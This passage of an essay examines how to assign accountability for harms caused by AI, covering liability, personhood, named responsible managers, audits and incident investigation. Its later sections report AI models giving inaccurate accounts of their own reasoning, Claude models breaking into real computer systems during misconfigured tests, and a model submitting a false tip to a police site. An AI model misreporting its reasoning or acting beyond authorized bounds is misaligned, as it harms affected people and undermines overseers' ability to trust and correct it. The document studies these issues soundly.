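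Criminal law is harder to adapt because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook imagines an AI agent that is given a lawful task and hires people online to carry out steps of a crime. The user did not ask for a crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the people hired may not know they are contributing to it. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for harm to the public.

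This is reasonable for a company that can test its system and pay a fine. It is much less reasonable for a worker who delivers a parcel for an unknown client, because a conviction would make that worker a moral crumple zone. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes a proposal by Florida's attorney general to impose fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

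### Overlapping liability

Custers and colleagues want to replace gaps in liability with overlaps. They describe four kinds of gap: nobody is liable, the wrong person is liable, several parties escape liability by blaming one another, or companies choose whichever legal system suits them. Under their proposal, everyone who develops, deploys or uses a complex technology would be presumed liable unless they proved that they had no control at all. Each would pay in proportion to their control. An engineer who could detect a danger but not remove it would be responsible only for warning others. Custers and colleagues would also adapt fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client, to make developers and deployers consider the interests of the people their systems affect.

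Reversing the burden of proof would help victims who cannot see inside the supply chain, but making each party pay only its own share could hurt them. Suppose Elena's injury had cost €100,000, with the app's developer 60% responsible, the sensor's maker 30% and her clinic 10%. If the developer were bankrupt, she would recover only €40,000. Under the Directive's rule, she could recover the full €100,000 from the sensor's maker if its product was also defective and helped cause the injury.

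Custers and colleagues concede that their proposal may discourage innovation, lead to disputes over shares, and encourage companies to learn as little as possible about their systems so they can deny having control. They also accept that it would leave some gaps, particularly for highly autonomous systems.

### Legal personhood for AI

Others would make the AI system itself liable, as companies are. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI agent could be sued without having the right to vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it is conscious.

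Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

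Unlike a ship, which is valuable and exists in only one place, an AI agent may have little money and many copies. Custers and colleagues object that an AI with legal personhood would need funds to pay compensation, and either enough understanding to make its own decisions or a representative to make them. They add that nobody has worked out what its rights and duties would be. A committee of the European Parliament once suggested legal personhood for robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea. Krook finds it impractical to hold AI agents criminally responsible.

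Legal personhood for AI systems could also obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. Suppose a company registers its delivery agent as a legal person and gives it €50,000. The agent causes €2 million of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 2.5% of their losses, and the company keeps whatever the agent has earned for it.

Defenders of personhood could answer that existing companies raise the same problem, and that the law could require insurance or let victims sue the humans as well. With those safeguards, personhood adds little in ordinary cases, because victims already have someone to sue. It would be useful mainly for agents that have no owner. List's condition that someone must accept liability before a high-stakes system operates would prevent many of those cases, provided that the liability outlasts the owner.

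### Payment and blame

Liability without fault does not close a gap in blame, because paying for a harm does not make the payer deserve blame for it. Taxpayers, for example, funded much of the compensation for Horizon's victims, though they had done nothing wrong. Payment can also hide who deserves blame, as when a company settles a claim privately before anyone has to explain what happened.

But liability does address some of the concerns about the gap. Victims receive money, and companies have a reason to be careful even when nobody could prove them careless. Companies also learn from claims what harm their products are causing. A developer that has paid ten people for the same dosing error can no longer say it was unaware of the problem, so it may be to blame for the eleventh injury even if it was not to blame for the first.

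### What has carried over to AI

Product liability has been extended to AI further than other forms of no-fault liability, since EU law now explicitly applies it to software. It worked for physical products because losses were predictable, which is only partly true of software. A kettle maker can expect about four claims every year, but the developer of a dosing app might have none for five years and then thousands after one bad update. Such losses are hard to price and could bankrupt a small developer.

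Vicarious liability does not literally cover AI systems, because a system cannot commit the wrong that the rule requires. German courts have reached a similar result by treating an AI system's statements as those of the company that uses it. This works well for Google, which can correct its system and afford to pay damages. It works less well for a small shop that rents a chatbot it cannot inspect, unless the shop can recover its losses from the developer.

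Corporate manslaughter law could apply to a death caused by AI without amendment, since the jury judges how managers organized the work, but it has not yet been used that way in practice. The recent convictions that Kingsley Napley lists involve ordinary dangers such as vehicles, electricity and unsafe buildings, and prosecutions under the Act have rarely succeeded against companies as large as the leading AI developers.

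These rules do little to help the benefits claimant. The new Directive does not apply, because the AI agent that stopped the payment injured nobody and damaged no property. The claimant must still appeal, and the appeal will succeed only if someone can show that the form arrived on day 20.

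## Making a named person responsible in advance

Liability rules determine who pays after a harm. An organization can also appoint someone in advance to prevent such harms, so that others can appropriately blame that person if they neglect the job. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility.

Many disasters result from the way an organization is set up, but Thompson doubts that looking for whoever designed it will achieve much. The structure is usually the work of many people over many years, some of whom have left, and the people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. He would still investigate the past, but mainly to learn which failures came from individuals and which from the structure. The organization would then appoint overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this duty, it will be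 clear whom to blame, however many people contribute to the next disaster.

Overseers have to be independent and well informed. Otherwise they could excuse a failure by pleading compulsion, if they were under heavy pressure, or ignorance, if they lacked information. But the two requirements conflict, because the best information about an organization often comes from years of working there and from friends who pass on what they hear, and both make it harder to judge the organization severely.

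### The drilling regulator and the rating agencies

Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Minerals Management Service had to both encourage offshore drilling and keep it safe. It granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations, and its top officials enjoyed perks from the industry. It also approved a BP spill response plan that included measures to protect walruses, which don't live in the Gulf.

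Thompson thinks the agency would probably have put promoting drilling ahead of safety even without the corruption. The government later split the agency into three to separate its tasks, but people who know enough to regulate drilling still tend to share the industry's background and outlook. Thompson would therefore add a council of citizens who are more willing to challenge experts, like one set up in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. The council would work alongside the regulator, because placing one above the other could duplicate work and would raise the question of who oversees the higher body.

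A higher overseer can avoid these problems if it has a different task. In Thompson's example, credit rating agencies gave their best ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis that began in 2007. The banks selling the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that gave honest low ratings would soon lose customers. In 2010, the US Senate voted for an independent board that would choose which agency rated each new security of this kind. The bank would still pay the agency but could no longer shop around for a favourable rating. The board would not repeat the agencies' work, and its records would show who had chosen each agency.

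Congress dropped the board from the final law, and a bill to require citizens' councils in other regions also failed. These cases therefore support Thompson's account of the problem better than they support his proposed solution.

Overseers also need power. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created the post of director of national intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies. Thompson notes that the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

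### Company officers in American law

American law makes some executives criminally liable for violations they had the power to prevent. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a small company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs. The company shipped some drugs that were mislabelled or too weak. Dotterweich took no personal part in the shipments, but a jury convicted him, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four.

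The Court explained the standard more fully in the case against John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found signs of rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. In 1975, the Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so. An officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but not merely by showing that he didn't know about it.

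Park was probably to blame, because the trouble in Philadelphia had given him a reason to doubt his subordinates. The penalty can be much heavier. In 2015, a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, to three months in jail each after the company's eggs spread salmonella. Prosecutors accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences, partly because it found them negligent about conditions on their farms. In both cases, the people convicted under the doctrine should have asked more questions, though the doctrine does not require prosecutors to prove negligence.

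The law behind these cases covers food, drugs and medical devices, including some medical software. It could already apply to the head of a company that sells a faulty AI diagnostic tool, but not to an executive whose AI agent wrongly stops benefit payments.

### Command responsibility

Military law holds commanders responsible in a similar way. In 1945, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had killed thousands of civilians in the Philippines. He argued that American attacks had cut him off from his men. The Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy, who had also dissented in Dotterweich's case, objected that the United States was punishing Yamashita for a loss of control that its own forces had caused.

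The statute of the International Criminal Court now sets a clearer standard. Commanders are responsible for crimes committed by troops under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take all reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba under this rule in 2016 for crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had made too little allowance for the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

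The rule of command responsibility does not transfer directly to autonomous weapons, because it depends on subordinates who commit crimes. A machine without a guilty mind commits no crime, even if it bombs surrendering soldiers, as in Sparrow's example. An officer who launches a weapon knowing it will do this can himself be guilty of a crime. An officer who only should have known is harder to convict, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Unless lawmakers extend the rule, commanders can therefore be liable for carelessly supervising people but often not for supervising machines just as carelessly.

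### Senior managers in British finance

In 2013, a British parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers.

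The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which firms must divide certain responsibilities, including finance, technology, outsourcing and the handling of whistleblowers, among their senior managers. The regulators approve these managers before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had, but Parliament changed this in 2016.

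In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA advises caution, because these managers were answering their own regulator. A separate survey of bank employees is somewhat more persuasive. The share who thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, though other changes in banking might explain the rise. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline people for breaking conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 such reports about senior managers, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 senior management posts.

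Penalties have been rare too. By about 2020, the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers, under a regime that covered nearly 50,000 firms. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* gives later figures of 68 investigations since 2017, about half of them closed, and final notices against two people. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports only one enforcement action in the first seven years. In 2018, the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, so his case did not involve the problem of many hands.

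A later case fits the regime's purpose better. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure the supplier was ready. The PRA did not have to show that he had written faulty code or known that the system would fail.

Managers may take more care because they fear for their careers, so the regime could be working even though there have been few penalties. But the threat may lose its effect if regulators seldom carry it out. In its 2026 policy statement, *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)*, the PRA said the regime was widely regarded as having made firms safer. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) nevertheless set out plans to halve the regime's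 administrative burden. Firms would no longer have a statutory duty to certify less senior staff every year, and could appoint some senior managers without prior approval. Those managers would have the same duties as before, so the regime would still make named people responsible in advance.

### What AI rules have borrowed

British financial regulators have applied the regime to AI without creating a new post for it. In 2020, the PRA preferred to use existing functions for new risks wherever possible. The FCA stated in 2024 that a manager's responsibilities include any use of AI in their area, so a bank's head of lending is responsible for how AI is used in lending.

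What counts as a reasonable step is less clear when a manager relies on a system that nobody fully understands. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need. Abarca's case suggests that a supplier's assurances alone are not enough.

AI-specific laws mostly put duties on companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. Its declaration that the system complies must give the signatory's name and position, but the Act does not make that person personally responsible for keeping the system safe. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models likewise penalizes companies. An earlier Californian bill would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.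 China, however, requires companies that register algorithms with its internet regulator to name a person responsible for algorithm security.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to Thompson's design. Developers that sign it agree to make particular executives responsible for managing the most serious risks, and to assign monitoring to another executive, who must not run research or product development. This separates conflicting tasks, as the American government did after the oil spill. But signing is voluntary, and the code imposes no personal penalty on an executive who does the job badly.

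### Becoming responsible by agreeing to it

People might be able to take on responsibility that they would not otherwise have. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of the job. They compared the commander to a patient who accepts the risks of an operation by consenting to it.

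The proposal does not work for blame. If the commander was careless, people can blame her whether or not she agreed to be responsible. If she took every reasonable precaution, her agreement does not put her at fault, just as a man cannot become guilty of a burglary by agreeing to be. Punishing her anyway would stigmatize someone who did nothing wrong as a war criminal. Letting her accept or refuse responsibility in each case would be less unfair, but she might then refuse it in the worst cases.

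Kiener makes the more modest claim that people can volunteer to answer for harm done by AI, before or after it happens, in much the way they make promises. Someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty that the friend can insist on or waive. Likewise, an engineer who takes responsibility for a surgical robot's mistake owes the patient an explanation and perhaps an apology, and the patient gains some control over what happens next. Only people who helped to develop or use the system can do this, because an offer from a stranger would mean little to the patient. An employer can also make answerability a condition of a job, since having to answer is a much lighter burden than punishment.

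Kiener argues that volunteering creates a duty that the patient's need for an explanation does not create on its own, because wanting someone to owe you something does not mean that they do. Even where people already have a vague duty to help, a volunteer gives the patient a particular person to turn to.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that developers should take responsibility for harm caused by their AI systems, even when they are not to blame, by explaining the harm, helping the victims and changing the system. Goetze bases this duty on "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one agent's influence ends and another's behaviour begins, as with parents and their children. Developers are entangled with an AI system because they chose its training data and decided when its training was complete.

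Goetze argues that the duty is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, so parents usually owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. This is an awkward basis for duties at work, because an engineer who sees the job only as a way to pay the rent would owe victims less than a devoted colleague who made the same decisions. It would be fairer to base the duty on how much each of them contributed to the harm.

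Neither account makes a careful person blameworthy, but Thompson's proposal does not require that. A person who accepts a post takes on ordinary duties and is at fault for neglecting them. If a manager agrees to test an AI agent every month and never does, people can blame the manager for that.

### Named managers and scapegoats

A company could use such a post to hire a scapegoat. It might pay a chief AI officer well, give the officer no say over what it releases, and dismiss the officer after a scandal, making the officer a moral crumple zone. It may be fair to dismiss someone who accepted that risk for money, but accepting it does not make them to blame for other people's decisions.

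The legal rules offer some protection against this. Park could have escaped conviction by showing that he was powerless, and British senior managers only have to take reasonable steps. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility according to how much prior control people had and what they personally expected to gain. That would direct attention to an executive who approved a risky release and stood to earn a bonus from it, even if someone else had the title of chief AI officer.

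In 2025, Schmitz and Bryson proposed that in public offices, every outcome, including those AI helped to produce, should be the responsibility of a person who has discretion and would mind being punished. Someone in a moral crumple zone would mind being punished but lacks discretion. The rule is meant to prevent what they call ethics sinks, in which people mistakenly treat an AI system as a moral agent and so fail to notice that no one is taking responsibility.

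Schmitz and Bryson add that officials must be able to check the system's output, though not necessarily how it works. For example, an official can read two documents to see whether an AI system has correctly marked the points in dispute. But a caseworker cannot tell from one file whether an 80% risk score is right, because checking it requires comparing many scores with what later happened. They allow for checks that leave some uncertainty, so a manager who had made that comparison could reasonably take responsibility for using the scores.

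### How far the remedy has reached AI

Senior managers in British finance already have personal duties that cover the use of AI in their areas. These duties are usually fair because managers can test a system, refuse to buy it or switch it off. Managers are in a weaker position when a supplier tells them little about its model, but they can still refuse to use it.

This approach has only partly carried over to AI developers. The EU code assigns responsibilities to executives, but it has less force than the British regime because it lacks personal penalties. Executives of a company that trains its own model are nevertheless well placed to take responsibility for it, because they have better access to information about it than any customer and can delay its release.

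In the benefits office, the ministry could make one official responsible for the whole process, from the post room to the AI agent. The official would need authority to change any part of it, and should not also be in charge of cutting costs. Suppose again that 24 of every 400 stoppages the agent proposes are wrong. The official could have a clerk search the unopened post for forms from 100 of the 400 claimants. At 15 minutes a search, this would take 25 hours and reveal about six mistakes. If the official never ordered such a check, they would have a poor excuse when the next claimant wrongly lost a payment.

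## Records, reasons and outside investigation

An official who never orders a search of the unopened post is unlikely to face blame if nobody outside the office learns that payments are stopping by mistake. Organizations have therefore also developed ways to get an account of what happened, whether or not anyone is at fault.

### Reasons, appeals and ombudsmen

Until 1970, New York could stop a family's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a family without income might not be able to wait for the result. Officials had to tell recipients in advance why they planned to stop the payments, and let them respond in person and question witnesses against them. Someone who had not made the original decision then had to rule on the case and state the reasons and evidence for the ruling.

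Such a hearing would probably have helped the claimant in the benefits office. "We have received no form" is a useful reason because the claimant can contradict it with proof of posting, and someone can then look through the post. A reason such as "Your case scored 0.83" gives the claimant nothing to contradict, so the duty to give reasons protects people only when they can check those reasons. The duty also costs money, which is partly why the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing.

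An ombudsman can help people who do not know how to appeal or cannot afford to. Sweden's parliament created the first such office in 1809. Ombudsmen investigate complaints free of charge and may notice that many people have the same problem, but most can only recommend a solution. They also depend on officials to tell them the truth, and Australian officials did not tell the ombudsman the truth about Robodebt.

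### Auditors and whistleblowers

An auditor can investigate before anyone complains, but needs some evidence from sources other than the people being audited, and an income that does not depend on pleasing them. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

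Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For randomly selected factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

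Employees often know about problems that no auditor would think to look for. Many countries forbid employers to dismiss people for reporting wrongdoing, but a law cannot easily protect whistleblowers from their colleagues. Roger Boisjoly, who had argued against launching Challenger, was shunned at Thiokol after he gave evidence to the Presidential Commission, and he soon left the company.

### Investigation without punishment

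Under international rules, the only purpose of investigating an aircraft accident is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, people suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's accident report as evidence. Courts and prosecutors can still act, but they have to establish fault themselves.

This separation exists mainly because people are more candid when their words cannot be used to punish them. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and handed it to NASA a year later, because pilots were reluctant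 to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

This arrangement works because investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, and because another body can punish serious wrongdoing.

### The 9/11 Commission

An inquiry that blames no one may also be too vague to prevent future failures. The 9/11 Commission's best-known finding was a "failure of imagination". Richard Falkenrath, a former aide in the Bush White House, called the report's assignment of responsibility "imprecise, anodyne and impersonal". The victims' families wanted the Commission to name officials so that the government would dismiss, discipline or at least shame them.

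Thompson shares the criticism, but he wants to learn which offices to change. For example, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had less access to the president under Bush than under Clinton. He accused Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, of not taking the threat seriously. If Rice was careless, the remedy might be a more careful successor, but if Clarke's post ranked too low, the White House needed to change the post, whoever held it. Thompson objects that an inquiry can't tell which explanation is right if it avoids judging individuals.

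He prefers the commission on the 2010 oil spill, whose seven members were mostly independent experts. It did not assign specific blame either, but it listed identifiable mistakes. Managers had approved riskier pipes than BP's standards allowed, and workers on the rig did not know who was in charge when it exploded. But naming many culprits is not enough. Dissenting members of the inquiry into the financial crisis objected in their minority report that "when everything is important, nothing is," because the inquiry had named so many.

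Thompson's criticism does not apply to aviation. Accident reports usually omit names but describe exactly what the captain, the air traffic controller or the maintenance manager did, which is the information he thinks reformers need. Describing actions without identifying people is harder near the top of a government, since there is only one national security adviser and any description of her decisions identifies her. The families' demand is also reasonable, but it calls for a separate body that can judge individuals, as aviation has, because an investigation designed to encourage candour cannot easily judge them too.

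### Explanations and logs

European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that giving her a mathematical formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company that made the assessment claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator had to examine the information and decide how much of it she could see.

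The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on many high-risk systems, although most of the rules for those systems do not apply yet. It also requires such systems to log events automatically, and organizations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short. If a tribunal heard the benefits claimant's appeal eight months after the payment stopped, the office might already have deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep it longer.

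### Whether a model's reasons can serve as an account

People can also ask an AI agent why it did something, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. These statements are not always accurate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the answer and separately worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

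In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Later that year METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, found that written reasoning was much more informative on problems too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps. These results concern older models, but they are a reason to test a newer model's explanations before relying on them.

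A more recent case allows a model's reasoning to be compared with what it said later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. SecurityWeek reports that in one incident, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the authorized exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in 1%. When asked afterwards, the model consistently said it had believed its actions were authorized.

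The agreement between the two makes the explanation more credible, but both came from the same model and could be wrong in the same way. The model also never described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning, although it had been told that it was in one. We cannot tell from the transcript alone whether that information affected what the model did.

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the stated reasons produced the decision. A judge may decide by instinct and work out the reasons later, and a higher court can still check whether the law and the evidence support them. Likewise, if the benefits agent reports that it stopped a payment because the scanning contractor had no record of a form, a tribunal can check whether the form arrived and whether its absence would justify the decision.

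When people need to know what caused a decision, for example because they suspect discrimination, the office has to test the stated reason by rerunning the case with a record of the form in the file. If the agent still usually stops the payment, the missing record was probably not the main cause. Someone at the office would also have to adopt the explanation and answer further questions about it, since the agent cannot be penalized in any way that matters to it. A model's stated reasons can therefore serve only as evidence in an account.

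### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The submission was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

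| Step | What happened | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic set the task and let the model use live websites | The company answered as a whole, not through whoever approved the task |
| Forum | The police, the White House and the press could ask questions | The police did not know there was anything to ask about until October |
| Account | Anthropic notified the police and published a report two days later | The report named none of the organizations affected and left out some details |
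| Judgment | The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" | They issued a statement, not a formal finding |
| Consequence | Anthropic received bad publicity, began changing its training and suspended live internet access in internal evaluations | It chose these changes itself |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company withheld the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but withholding the names left the public dependent on the police for some of the facts. The process still meets Bovens's definition of accountability.

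The case is not a responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted that the model would choose this form, but anyone who lets a model carry out tasks on random live websites should expect it to submit something it shouldn't. That is enough for blame by Thompson's standard. Anthropic could have blocked submissions or used copies of the pages. The blame is small because the harm was small, though that was partly luck, since a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

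The delay is more troubling, because keeping records did not ensure that anyone noticed the problem promptly. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the cybersecurity incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set that contained a fourth. Staff found that one only while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Developers therefore have little choice but to use models for this work, even though a model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking.

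### Reporting incidents and protecting informants

California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU imposes similar duties for serious incidents. Both mainly cover grave harm or the risk of it, so the Philadelphia tip probably falls below their thresholds. Aviation's scheme is useful largely because it collects near misses such as United's. A similar scheme for AI would collect false tips that a spam filter happened to catch.

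Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) that incident reporting and independent safety bodies should now matter more than audits of companies that only use someone else's model. This is sensible when the fault lies in the model, because those companies cannot see or correct the cause, but this change would not help with the benefits office's scanning delay.

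California also protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to manage critical risks, but useful information can come from other people too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work. They had been able to do this for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

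### Safety cases and METR's assessment

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. A critic can examine each step of a safety case, but the document is of little use if its writers assume the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. He named ten individuals he held responsible, which shows that an inquiry can criticize particular people as well as an organization.

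Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose for its models. METR has reviewed several of them, and its ability to publish critical findings makes it a real check on the developer. In May, METR (2026) found that one report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, partly because it relied on a weak survey.

METR's largest review so far examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

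Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

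Access to the private evidence made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. The private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

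Readers of METR's findings cannot see the underlying evidence, just as readers of a company's accounts cannot see the invoices and rely on an auditor who has. Financial auditors follow public standards and a regulator can inspect their work, but no comparable body checked METR's. METR refused payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to return. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets suggests a better arrangement, in which a public authority sees the confidential evidence and decides how much of it to release.

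### The deadline of 31 December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as voluntary, with internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January.

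The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on the minimum standards for the controls. Faisal (2026) also points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the results from Gujarat support her concern. The task force could follow Gujarat's example by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

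### How much has transferred

Record-keeping has transferred well from organizations to AI because developers already keep detailed logs, though someone still has to search them in time. European law has partly extended the duty to give reasons to AI. This duty works where people can check the reasons and a human reviewer can change the decision, but people can't check a model's own explanation without further evidence.

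The AI industry has adopted outside audit and investigation mostly in form. METR's reviews are serious work, and the Accord may produce more of them, but both depend on the developer's cooperation. An airline, by contrast, cannot stop the NTSB from examining a flight recorder or remove the most important evidence from the NTSB's report. The European Commission's powers have been closer to the NTSB's since August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and evaluate the models itself. But it can also fine developers, so their employees have less reason to be candid with it than pilots have with NASA.
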